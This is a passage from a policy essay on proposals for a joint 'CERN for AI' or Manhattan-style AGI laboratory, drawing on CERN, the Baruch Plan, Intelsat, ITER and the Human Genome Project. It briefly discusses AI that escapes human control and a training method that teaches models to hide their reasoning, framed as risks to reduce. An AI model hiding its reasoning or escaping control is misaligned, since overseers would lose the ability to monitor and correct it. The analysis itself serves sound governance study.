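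This plan conflicts with CFG's on several points. CFG wants private investment, while Hoos and Irgens would exclude it to keep companies from influencing decisions. CFG rejects a treaty because negotiating one could take years, and recommends a type of EU partnership instead. The EU's supercomputing programme used that form and was running ten months after the Commission proposed it. Hoos and Irgens would answer that a body set up this quickly can lose its funding just as fast. CFG's figures give some support for this, since its budget covers three years and AI chips last about four.

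European scientists also disagree about whether to have a single site. A group advising the Commission proposed a distributed institute, and Hoos replied that "any moonshot effort needs a visible focal point". The advisers say in Science|Business' *How Europe can show leadership for AI in science* that they found no consensus among scientists. A network may be adequate for helping biologists or historians use AI, but training a frontier model requires chips that are close together.

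The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a related plan that extends beyond Europe, in which medium-sized economies would pool their chips, experts and data to develop competitive models. It estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%. Belfield had imagined a similar project as a fallback for allies that the United States shut out of its own, but thought they would much prefer to join the American one.

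### Two American plans with opposite aims

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would fund long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would give the industry's orders the highest priority rating, so that suppliers had to fill them before other orders.

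Despite its name, this programme need not involve a central laboratory. Private companies could keep building the models, with more money and better access to supplies. The programme is meant to solve national rivalry by winning, and it would do nothing about profit incentives. It would probably make racing worse, because a Chinese government that believed the programme might succeed would have a strong reason to speed up too.

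In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls for the government to nationalise AI companies and pay their owners nothing. He regards this as a question of sovereignty, because a few very rich people control a technology that he compares to a weapon of mass destruction. He finds it shocking that researchers such as Hubinger keep developing AI even though they think it might kill everyone.

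Both plans would use the Defense Production Act. The commission would use it to help companies get supplies, and Ackerman would use it to take them over. The act suits the commission's purpose better, because it mainly lets the government make companies fill its orders first. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, and the Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property. At recent valuations, compensating the owners of Anthropic and OpenAI alone would cost about $2.75 trillion. Belfield considers nationalisation very unlikely for these reasons.

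Nationalisation would remove the private profit motive more completely than any other plan here. But it would not end the rivalry with China, and a government that owned the companies might decide to develop AI faster. A state-owned AI industry that raced as hard as it could could even satisfy both Ackerman and the commission.

### How the designs compare

The table puts the designs side by side. Some entries on secrecy are inferences from the institutions the designs would copy.

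| Design | Mission | Members | Money | Control | Secrecy | May others build frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project | Safety research | Many states, with help from companies | Mainly states | Shared, details open | Protects companies' models | Yes |
| MAGIC | Build advanced AI safely | States that sign up | Member states | Member states | Very high | No |
| Brundage's four-step plan | Make AI secure and safe, then superhuman | US and allies, later everyone | Governments and companies | Shared, details open | Weights secret, project open | Perhaps not once the coalition is large |
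| US-led allied partnership | Build frontier AI with a safe lead over China | US, allies and companies | Governments and investors | US government | High | Yes, but without the best chips |
| Intelsat for AGI | Build AGI and share its commercial benefits | US and other countries | Members' investments | Votes weighted by investment | Probably high for weights | Perhaps, after consulting the project |
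| CFG's European laboratory | Trustworthy AI and European growth | European states and Canada | Public and private | Member states | Two tiers | Yes |
| Single European centre | Scientific strength and independence | EU states and like-minded countries | Public only | Scientists and politicians from each member | Low, if it copies CERN | Yes |
| Manhattan-style programme | Reach AGI first | US | Congress | US government, through contracts | Probably high | Yes |
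| Nationalisation | Public control | US | No payment to owners | US government | Unclear | Existing US owners could not |

At least four of these proposals are called "CERN for AI" or take CERN as their model, but they can't all go ahead, because a country that joined MAGIC would have to forbid the frontier models that CFG wants Europe to be able to build. People also use the name for much smaller projects. Science|Business' *EU science advisers back call for a ‘CERN for AI’* (2024) describes a plan to help scientists develop AI tools for their own research. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) mentions a decentralised network for sharing computing power and data that its supporters also call a CERN for AI. A politician who endorses a "CERN for AI" could therefore mean anything from buying chips for scientists to closing companies such as OpenAI.

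Other labels are no more reliable. Brundage thinks "CERN" suggests global, civilian aims and "Manhattan Project" suggests national, military ones, but he admits that neither term has an agreed definition. Hoos, now a strict defender of the CERN model, earlier called for a Manhattan Project-style public effort to build an ethical and transparent European AI model, according to Science|Business' *Call for the EU to build publicly funded cutting-edge artificial intelligence*.

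This ambiguity lets supporters claim the benefits of one version while proposing another. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the politically realistic version, a new laboratory that tries to catch up, would probably do little for safety. It argues that having all the companies pause and merge would help a lot but is probably unrealistic. The post recommends an international treaty on "red lines" that no developer may cross, followed by an inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy.

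The post's argument depends on AI safety being held back mainly by a lack of enforcement and political will rather than a lack of research. If that is right, a safety institute or a European laboratory would mostly produce knowledge that companies were free to ignore. But Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence suggests that research is a bottleneck too. Inspectors could stop a company from crossing a red line, but they could not tell it how to build the system safely. If so, the modest proposals are worth more than the post implies, although none of them would give researchers the extra time they might need.

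## What do CERN, the Manhattan Project and other joint projects show?

Governments have pooled or taken over important technologies before. Most designs for a central AI laboratory borrow from one of these episodes, and six of them come up often.

| Project | Purpose | First proposal to founding | Cost | Who decides | Secrecy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Basic research in particle physics | 1949 to 1954 | About 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year now | Member states, one vote each | Publishes its results | Leading laboratory in its field |
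| Manhattan Project | Build an atomic bomb before Germany | 1939 to 1942 | About $2 billion at the time | US president and army | Extreme | Bomb in July 1945 |
| Atomic Development Authority | Keep atomic energy peaceful | Proposed in 1946, never founded | Never settled | A UN body | Countries would share secrets in stages | Arms race |
| Intelsat | Global satellite communications | 1960 to 1964 | $200 million raised by its American member | Members, with votes based on usage | Shared its technology with members | Global coverage in 1969, privatised in 2001 |
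| ITER | Show that nuclear fusion can produce useful energy | 1985 to 2006 | Over €20 billion, from an estimate of about €5 billion | Seven members, unanimously on the biggest questions | Shares its technology with members | Still under construction |
| Human Genome Project | Read the human genetic code | 1985 to 1990 | $2.7 billion in 1991 prices | Funding agencies, without a treaty | Published data daily | Finished in 2003, two years early |

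### CERN had no commercial rivals

The French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a joint European laboratory in a message to a conference in Lausanne in December 1949. Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* reproduces the documents that followed, from a UNESCO resolution in 1950 to the convention that twelve countries agreed in 1953 and that came into force in September 1954. Hoos and Irgens explain that Europe's best physicists were leaving for the United States, and that no European country could compete with the superpowers alone. Because none of the founding countries had a lead to lose, they gave up very little by joining.

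CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives each member country one vote on the governing Council. A simple majority settles ordinary questions, but two thirds of the countries voting must approve the budget, and a new country can join only if every member agrees. Countries pay in proportion to their national income, although the Council can cap a country's share. Staff may not take instructions from any government.

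Germany now pays about a fifth of the members' contributions to CERN and has one vote out of 25. It can accept this because it risks little if it loses a vote about particle physics. If the United States joined an AI laboratory on the same terms with 24 other countries, and earned half of the group's combined income, it would pay half of the contributions and have 4% of the votes.

The convention also says that CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must make its results generally available, but members may withhold information if they think sharing it would harm their security. An AI laboratory would find it harder to be open, because a model that helps scientists find security flaws can also help criminals find them.

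CERN had scientific rivals. In 1952 some of its planners visited Brookhaven National Laboratory near New York, where American physicists told them about a new way of using magnets to keep a beam of particles narrow. CERN redesigned its first large accelerator around the idea. The accelerator started up in 1959 and was the most powerful in the world until Brookhaven completed a stronger one the next year. The Americans had no commercial reason to keep the idea secret, because nobody was going to sell particle beams. An AI developer that gave away an equally good idea might lose billions of dollars in sales.

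CERN is therefore good evidence that countries can run a large laboratory together for decades, but poor evidence that such a laboratory could keep up with companies or stay calm while they pulled ahead. It has also never had to spend anywhere near as much as frontier AI requires. Feresin (2026), in *CERN's next giant leap is a machine that could unlock the universe*, reports that CERN wants to build a ring about 90 kilometres long, far bigger than its present machine, for about 15 billion francs. That is roughly 2% of what Anthropic has committed to spend on computing power and infrastructure.

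### The Manhattan Project outlived its purpose

President Roosevelt approved a full effort to build an atomic bomb in October 1941, and the army tested one in July 1945, less than four years later. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money, and employed about 125,000 people at its peak. People usually cite it as evidence that a government can develop a technology very quickly by putting one organisation in charge.

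General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, divided the work into compartments so that most people knew only what their own job required. Most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing what it was for, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. But compartments slowed the science. At Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, the director Robert Oppenheimer insisted on weekly meetings for them to discuss the whole problem.

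Despite the Manhattan Project's secrecy, the Soviet Union learned about it through spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord considers these leaks and concludes that an AI project as well guarded as Los Alamos would still lose its key ideas, and that rivals would stay close behind. If he is right, it would be a mistake for a central laboratory to delay safety work until it was about to build very powerful AI, counting on its lead to give it time.

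Fear of a German bomb had justified the Manhattan Project. An opinion article in Common Dreams argues that the German threat had largely subsided early on. German scientists never came close to a bomb, but the Americans learned this only in November 1944, from documents they captured in Strasbourg. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project, but almost nobody followed. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, the project continued with Japan as the target. In July, about 70 scientists signed a petition to Truman against using the bomb unless Japan had first refused detailed surrender terms, but it never reached him.

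In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) examined the scientists' reasons for continuing to work on the atomic bomb, as recorded in Richard Rhodes's history, and found them strikingly similar to some that AI developers give today. This weakens the case that the AI race is driven mainly by profit. The scientists had no financial stake in the bomb, and the chemical company DuPont, which built the plutonium reactors, took a fee of one dollar. Once so many people had organised their lives around finishing the bomb, work could continue without the original reason for it, even with no pressure from investors.

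The Manhattan Project most resembles AI development in the fear that a rival will get there first, and differs most in ownership. As an opinion article in the South China Morning Post points out, the US government was in charge of the Manhattan Project even though companies did much of the work. By contrast, its Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in 2025 to speed up science with AI, depends on private technology companies. Roosevelt also had no existing bomb industry to buy out or shut down.

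### The plan to hand over the bomb

Only one of these episodes closely resembles an exclusive project, and it failed. In January 1946 the American secretary of state set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study how the world might control atomic energy. A group of consultants that included Oppenheimer did most of the work, and in March they proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, with a worldwide monopoly on dangerous atomic work. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, this meant everything to do with raw materials, the plants that made bomb material, and research on explosives. Countries could still do other research and run safe power reactors, under licence.

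The consultants began by trying to design a system of inspections, but *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains that the facts led them to abandon inspection as the main safeguard. If every country may enrich uranium for its power stations, an inspector who finds an enrichment plant has to work out what the country intends to do with it, and the country may change its mind later. When only the authority may enrich uranium, finding any other plant is enough to prove a violation. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concludes that without national rivalry the problem becomes "both hopeful and manageable".

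The same reasoning supports an exclusive AI project. If nobody else may train frontier models, inspectors only have to establish that a huge unlicensed training run is taking place, without judging whether the model is safe.

But the authority would still have to know what it could safely leave in private hands. The consultants believed that they could "denature" nuclear fuel so that nobody could make a bomb from it, but this turned out to be technically impossible. An AI authority could make a similar mistake by leaving smaller models uncontrolled just before somebody discovered how to make them dangerous.

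Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, but Baruch changed it first. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), he added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which no country could veto, and returned much of the mining to private companies. Under his version, countries would begin by revealing their uranium supplies, while the United States would hand over its bombs only at the end. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse. Under his plan, countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and the veto would stay.

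On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But the plan also needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. According to a US Department of Energy history, the plan was a dead letter by early 1947.

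### Why it failed

Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, America's ignorance of its research and of its uranium. The United States, he said, was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Gromyko's timetable had the opposite fault, because the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before they could be confident that nobody was secretly building any.

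Inspections could not easily solve this. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb. The Soviets also did not trust the proposed authority to be neutral. One of their scientific advisers expected any such body to be "in reality, probably… American".

By then neither government really wanted an agreement. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses documents from Stalin's archive to show that he followed the negotiations closely. But he had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, American officials had also lost hope by mid-1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda.

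The Americans were overconfident as well. Groves thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and high-grade uranium to catch up soon. The official history, *The Manhattan Project*, records that two government science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in September 1944 that the lead would last three or four years at most. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the American test. The two countries had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

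Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning it had several sufficient causes. They doubt that better diplomacy would have helped, and think agreement would have required drastically different conditions, such as equal military power or much less conflict over Europe and Asia. A single case can't prove this. And since neither side was negotiating sincerely at the end, the plan's failure doesn't show what would happen to a sincere offer.

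The problem of who goes first would probably return in any talks with China about an exclusive AI project. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that rivals will not consider a proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead. They contrast the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Rivals in AI may not reach a similar balance. Zaidi and Dafoe note that a country gains little from extra nuclear weapons once it can retaliate after any attack, but there is no obvious level at which more capable AI stops being useful.

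Still, the episode shows that governments can take radical ideas seriously. Within months of the United States first using the most powerful weapon in the world, officials in Washington were discussing whether to give it up. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this willingness to the shock of a spectacular new technology and a widespread feeling that ordinary politics had failed.

### Intelsat shared a lead

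The United States was well ahead in communications satellites in the early 1960s and could have built a worldwide system alone, but it chose to build one with its allies. Forethought explains that President Kennedy wanted a quick victory in the space race and influence in developing countries, and that a purely American system would have made a worse impression. The United States also needed other countries to set aside radio frequencies and allow ground stations.

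The likely alternative was a private monopoly. The telephone company AT&T told regulators in 1960 that it planned its own satellite system. Most of its international customers were calling between America and Europe, so it had little reason to serve poorer countries. Its type of satellite also needed expensive ground stations. In 1962 Congress created a new company, COMSAT, to build the system with foreign partners. Private shareholders owned COMSAT, but the president appointed three of its 15 directors. COMSAT then negotiated the use of a different type of satellite that stays above the same point on the Earth and needs simpler ground stations.

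Intelsat was founded only two years after that law. Its first satellite went up in April 1965, and the network covered every continent in time to broadcast the moon landing in 1969. The Americans moved fast by negotiating with a small group (European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia) and by signing interim agreements that left the hardest questions for later.

Under those agreements, votes depended on how much each country was expected to use the system. The United States began with 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%, so the other members could not outvote it. But 14 kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes on top of the American share. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the Americans had to win over at least some Europeans. For certain decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without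 agreement, so European countries could delay these decisions but not block them for ever.

The United States promised to renegotiate in exchange for early control of Intelsat. New agreements took effect in 1973, capping the American vote at 40% and moving management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself. The Americans had expected to lose influence but thought the bargain worthwhile because they cared most about the early choices about technology.

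That is also the main reason to doubt that the same bargain would work for AI. If the first country to control a superintelligent system could keep its advantage permanently, a promise to share power ten years later would be worth very little to its partners. Military use would also be a problem. In Intelsat's case, armed forces built separate satellites for their secrets, but building separate military AI systems would defeat the purpose of a joint project meant to end a race.

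Intelsat kept a near-monopoly for more than a decade, then lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables. After the Cold War, the United States had little reason to support it, and it became a private company in 2001. Forethought treats Intelsat's early years as proof that countries can jointly build something of commercial and strategic value. That seems right, but Intelsat never had to make its members wait for safety reasons.

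The government also had leverage over AT&T that it lacks over AI companies, because it owned every rocket that could launch a satellite. AT&T had to pay NASA to launch its experimental satellite Telstar in 1962. Congress also intervened before the company had a worldwide business to defend.

### ITER and the price of sharing the work

ITER is a fusion reactor under construction in southern France. It should produce ten times as much heat as operators put into its fuel, which would help show that fusion, the process that powers the sun, could generate electricity. Its members are the European Union, the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea, so ITER is evidence that rival powers can build an advanced technology together. Russia kept delivering parts after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

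ITER has progressed slowly. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed a joint fusion project in 1985, but the members did not sign the founding agreement until 2006. The United States left in the late 1990s and came back in 2003. The original schedule had the reactor starting up in 2016. The schedule ITER published in 2024 has research starting in 2034 and full operation with fusion fuel in 2039.

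Part of the trouble comes from contributions in kind. The European Union bears about 45% of the construction cost and the other members about 9% each, but they contribute mostly by making components at home. Members like this because their own companies get the work and learn the technology, but it leaves the central organisation dependent on suppliers it cannot dismiss. Six members made superconducting wire for a single set of magnets. South Korea and Europe split the nine sections of the reactor vessel, and engineers found that the edges of the first ones were too uneven to weld together as planned.

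The delays have other causes besides sharing. Nobody has built such a machine before, and French regulators stopped part of the assembly in 2022 over safety questions. But an AI laboratory that took contributions in kind could easily have similar problems with sharing. One country might supply chips that worked badly with another's, or insist on hosting a data centre too far from the rest to be useful for training.

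ITER's members can tolerate a delay of two decades because commercial fusion power is still a long way off. A joint frontier AI laboratory that fell even two years behind would probably be irrelevant if companies were free to keep building their own frontier models. If it were the only frontier project allowed, delay would matter much less for safety and could even help.

### A public project with a private competitor

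The Human Genome Project is the closest precedent for a public laboratory competing with a company. American government agencies started it in 1990 with a budget of $3 billion and a deadline of 2005. Laboratories in Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China also took part. The funding agencies and the largest laboratories coordinated the work among themselves, without a treaty or international voting system. In 1996 they agreed to publish new stretches of DNA sequence within 24 hours.

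In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, soon named Celera, to sequence the human genome by 2001 for about a tenth of the public Human Genome Project's budget. Celera planned to sell access to its database and patent some genes. It used a faster method and could download everything the public laboratories published.

The public project responded by bringing its deadline forward to 2003 and deciding to produce a rough draft first. Both sides announced their drafts at the White House in June 2000. The public draft covered about 90% of the part of the genome that the scientists aimed to sequence, and had around 150,000 gaps. By April 2003 the project had reduced these to fewer than 400.

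Public ownership kept the Human Genome Project's data free, which benefited later research and product development. The economist Heidi Williams compared genes that Celera had sequenced first, and temporarily controlled, with genes that were public from the start. She found that Celera's control reduced later research and product development by about 20% to 30%. Coral's *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence* argues that the project is a better guide for AI than nuclear weapons.

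The Human Genome Project is less encouraging about safety. Its scientists had no shareholders, but they still changed their plans because a rival might finish first. At worst, hurrying left them with a draft whose gaps they could fill in later, whereas a frontier laboratory might not get the chance to correct a dangerous model after releasing it. Publishing everything would also help a less careful competitor, as it helped Celera.

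### The case against nuclear analogies

Three of the six projects deal with nuclear technology, and two of those with the bomb. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy. Gibbons also examines the comparison between an American president, who can order a nuclear strike alone, and the head of an AI company, who can decide to release a powerful model. But Gibbons finds this comparison useful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility.

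But a nuclear strike kills people directly, whereas a released model does harm later, when some of its users misuse it. The army never had to consider giving the public access to atomic bombs, but a central AI laboratory that wanted to spread the benefits of its work would have to decide whether to release each model, much as companies do. Gibbons thinks the US government needs more time to prepare for these threats, which is a reason to pace development rather than run a crash programme.

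Others object to the nuclear analogy because AI is useful throughout the economy, hard to detect and mostly in private hands, and because experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks critics misunderstand what the analogy is for. A failed nuclear policy can still be a useful warning, and the Baruch Plan makes it easier to discuss ambitious proposals without seeming absurd.

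Some lessons from these projects apply to AI better than others. The quarrel over who should disarm first could arise over any powerful technology, but the Manhattan Project's speed is a less reliable guide. In 1941, physicists already understood fission well enough to know what they were trying to build, and a successful test would prove they had built it. Nobody has an equally clear plan for aligning superintelligence, or a single test that would prove the plan had worked. Money and urgency might therefore speed up a laboratory's work on capabilities much more than its work on safety.

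The historian Adam Tooze (2026) has a more general worry about historical comparisons. In *Against historic normalization*, he argues that people make them because they are comforting, and that the nuclear arms race comforts us because the world survived it. If it had ended in nuclear war, few people would recommend any part of it as a model.

### When states pool a technology

States have shared a technology when each expected to gain more than it gave up. CERN's founders could not afford to compete alone, and ITER's members wanted to split the cost of an expensive project that might fail. The United States could pay for its own satellites, but it wanted frequencies, ground stations and goodwill that only other countries could provide. International control of atomic weapons, proposed in 1946, would have required the United States to give up its most powerful weapon and the Soviet Union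 to give up its chance of getting one, and neither thought the promised security was worth it.

By this standard, a joint safety institute should be the easiest kind of central laboratory to set up, because a country can help pay for shared research and keep its own AI industry. An American-led partnership with allies is also plausible, because the United States depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its chips. An exclusive project that included China would be much harder, because both governments would have to believe that racing was more dangerous than giving up the chance to win.

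According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Stalin does not seem to have feared a nuclear arms race, and most American officials were not looking more than about ten years ahead. Their successors might be easier to persuade that an AI race is dangerous, because an AI system that nobody could control would also threaten the country that built it, whereas a country's bombs mainly threatened its enemies. But leaders would have to be convinced of that danger before they had seen it.

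The fastest projects also gave one country control. The Manhattan Project answered to one government, and Intelsat's founders accepted American dominance for the first few years. ITER spread power more evenly and took 21 years to get from a summit to a treaty. A central AI laboratory would therefore be quickest to set up if one country controlled it, but countries outside it would have most reason to fear that arrangement.

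It may help to settle domestic questions before negotiating with other countries, as *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) recommends for AI. Congress decided who would run American satellites before international negotiations began. But in 1946 it was still fighting over civilian and military control of atomic energy during the international talks. Zaidi and Dafoe think this fight made international control a more partisan issue and took up time that scientists might have spent campaigning for it.

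Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and people remember them partly because they were unusual. But they suggest that a government's leverage over private developers matters a great deal. Washington controlled the rockets that AT&T needed, so it could choose a joint project over a private one. It had no similar leverage over Celera, and the public project ended up in a race with the company. With AI, the nearest equivalent to the rockets is probably the supply of advanced chips, which the United States controls only with its allies' help.

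## Would a single laboratory without a profit motive be safer?

If governments used their control of advanced chips to gather frontier development into one public laboratory, that laboratory would have no domestic competitors and no shareholders. Either change might make it more careful, but a laboratory without shareholders can still race against rivals, so each effect needs its own evidence.

### What a merger could improve

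Developers that merge stop racing each other, so the head of a central laboratory who wanted three more months of testing would not have to worry about what another American company might release in the meantime.

A merger also increases the lead over whoever stays outside. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead so that it could "cash in" part of it, for instance by doing extra alignment work at the most dangerous stage. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reject this argument in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, for reasons explained below.

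Safety findings would also spread faster within a single laboratory. If a company discovers that a training method teaches models to hide their reasoning, its competitors may keep using that method until the company publishes, and the company may withhold details that would reveal how it trains its own models. A single laboratory could apply the discovery to all its training runs the next day.

Having fewer developers also means fewer chances for something to go wrong. If each of five developers had an independent 10% chance of building an AI that escaped control, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. For one laboratory it would be 10%. Real developers use similar methods and would often fail in similar ways, so the true benefit is smaller. But Rendall and colleagues point out a related problem called the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer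 decides for everybody when developers disagree about what is safe.

Finally, a laboratory that sells nothing loses no income by holding a model back. But Belfield's partnership, CFG's European laboratory and the plans based on Intelsat all keep some commercial income, and so keep some reason to hurry.

### Forethought's doubts

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines most of these benefits and finds them weaker than they look. It describes the overall effect of merging as very unclear, but tentatively concludes that it would be harmful, mainly because one project would hold so much power. However, much of the paper is about racing and security.

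Forethought notes that teams inside one project can still race each other, and that regulation might restrain separate companies well enough. Competition also encourages a race to the top and gives rivals a reason to examine each other's systems. If a laboratory's test for deception had a flaw that let every model pass, a competitor would gain by exposing it, whereas the laboratory's own staff would have to embarrass their colleagues to do so.

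A single laboratory might also try fewer ideas. If five developers each pursued a different approach to alignment, and each approach had an independent 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 67%. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends giving each line of safety research its own team, because nobody knows which will produce results. That would preserve much of the variety, though the same managers would still decide which ideas deserved a team. Having more developers makes it more likely that at least one finds an approach that works, which would be enough, but also that at least one fails disastrously.

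Whether a single project would be more secure is just as uncertain. Forethought expects that the project's model weights would be harder to steal, but that China would try harder to steal them. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that companies may be unable to keep out well-equipped states without government help. But Forethought sees no reason in principle why a government couldn't help several companies at once. If so, the risk of theft is more a reason for government involvement than for a merger.

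Two years ago, Forethought assumed that governments could probably regulate the worst effects of racing between Western companies. The US government has since shown that it can take a model off the market within days, but Congress has not limited how fast companies may advance. Forethought also hoped that races to the top would partly offset races to the bottom, but the AI Safety Index shows little sign of that so far.

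The verdict also depends on how dangerous misaligned AI is. Forethought put that risk below 10%, acknowledged that many people's estimates were higher, and said that a larger danger from AI takeover might outweigh its worries about power. Someone who agrees with Hubinger's higher estimate could accept most of Forethought's reasoning and still favour a merger.

Forethought's most useful conclusion may be that the quality of the design matters more than the number of projects. It has since looked for the best feasible version of an international project in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), but it describes most of that work as unfinished and does not plan to continue it.

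### States race too

An American laboratory with no domestic rivals would still face competition from China. Forethought points out that speeding up American development could reduce racing, since a country with a large lead could slow down later and still stay ahead. But centralisation might not widen the American lead. China could merge its own developers, perhaps more efficiently, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A central project could also be slow and bureaucratic.

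Politics might stop the laboratory from using its lead to pause. A government that had persuaded voters to fund the project in order to beat China would find it hard to pause just as victory seemed close. Hastings-Woodhouse also expects an American government project to aim to reach AGI before the country's adversaries do. She warns that a careless project could damage national security more than the present arrangement does.

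Rendall and colleagues' October 2026 paper describes three dangers in a race between the United States and China. The United States might lose it. The race might lead to war, for example because one country feared the other was about to gain a permanent advantage, or because a government let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons. Or people might lose control of AI altogether, in which case neither country would win.

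They also doubt that China is currently racing towards superintelligence. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and Chinese leaders do not obviously talk or act in public as if they were trying to get there first. American behaviour is also inconsistent with a race, since Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China. Much of the lobbying that promotes the idea of a race comes from American technology companies, which have an interest in promoting it.

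Public behaviour is weak evidence of a secretive government's plans, and Chinese developers are close behind, whatever China's leaders intend. But if Rendall and colleagues are right, the risk of an American merger provoking China is greater, because a country that is holding back has much more room to speed up than one already developing AI as fast as it can.

They object that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and that the American government would use its lead to work on safety. They write that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. That may be slightly harsh after the White House accord of September 2026, but the accord does not oblige anyone to wait.

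Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research could succeed even if more ambitious schemes fail, because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligent system. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing alignment research in the same way would provide one of the main benefits of a merger, even if the laboratories stayed separate.

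### How much caution a merger buys

Suppose that the leading American company will reach a dangerous level of capability in 18 months, a second American company in 24 months and a foreign rival in 27 months. The leader can stop at the dangerous level for up to six months before anyone catches up. If the two American companies merge and nobody changes speed, the merged laboratory can stop for up to nine months, which is three months longer.

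If the merged laboratory works f times as fast as the leader did, and the foreign rival works r times as fast as before, the number of months available for caution is

27 / r − 18 / f.

| Scenario | Leader reaches the dangerous level | Nearest rival reaches it | Months available for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | Month 18 | Month 24 | 6 |
| Merger, no change of speed | Month 18 | Month 27 | 9 |
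| Merger, bureaucracy makes the laboratory 10% slower | Month 20 | Month 27 | 7 |
| Merger, rival 20% faster | Month 18 | Month 22.5 | 4.5 |
| Merger, laboratory 50% faster | Month 12 | Month 27 | 15 |
| Merger, both 50% faster | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 |

If pooling chips does not speed up the laboratory, the rival needs to work only 12.5% faster to cancel the whole benefit. Pooling can make the lead much longer, but only if the rival does not match the speedup. If both work 50% faster, the laboratory has the same six-month lead that the leading company had without a merger. It is also worse off, because a rival now arrives in month 18 instead of month 24, and safety researchers have lost half a year.

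Extra speed gives researchers more time with the dangerous model itself, though it never postpones the rival's arrival. Researchers probably learn more from working with that model than with weaker ones, but the laboratory also has to guard it for longer.

The result depends heavily on the gap between the American companies. Six months is a large gap, since they are usually closer. If the second company were only two months behind, the leader could stop for two months on its own, and a merger would extend this to nine months. The rival would then have to work 35% faster to cancel the gain. A merger is therefore most valuable when the companies are nearly level, as they are now.

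However, a law could have much the same effect. If it made both companies stop at the dangerous level until month 27, the leader would wait nine months without a merger. If the law were enforceable, the merger's remaining advantages would be pooled chips and shared findings. A law might also alarm China less than a crash programme would.

These figures are the most time a laboratory could devote to caution, and it might devote none. Even the best case in the table adds only nine months to the time the leader had anyway, less than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

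### Do public operators take more care?

Removing the profit motive would help only if public bodies behaved better than companies. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) expected them to behave worse. A company can often pass the cost of obeying a rule on to its customers, whereas a public agency has to persuade politicians to raise its budget or its prices. Regulators also have less power over an agency, because it pays fines with public money and they cannot threaten to put it out of business. They could not close the US Navy for polluting, for example.

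To test this, they compared public and private operators doing the same work under the same American laws. They used records from 2000 to 2011 for 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals covered by the Clean Air Act, and from 2010 to 2013 for 4,277 larger water utilities covered by the Safe Drinking Water Act. They controlled for factors such as operator size and local income.

Public operators broke the rules more often. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) summarises the differences:

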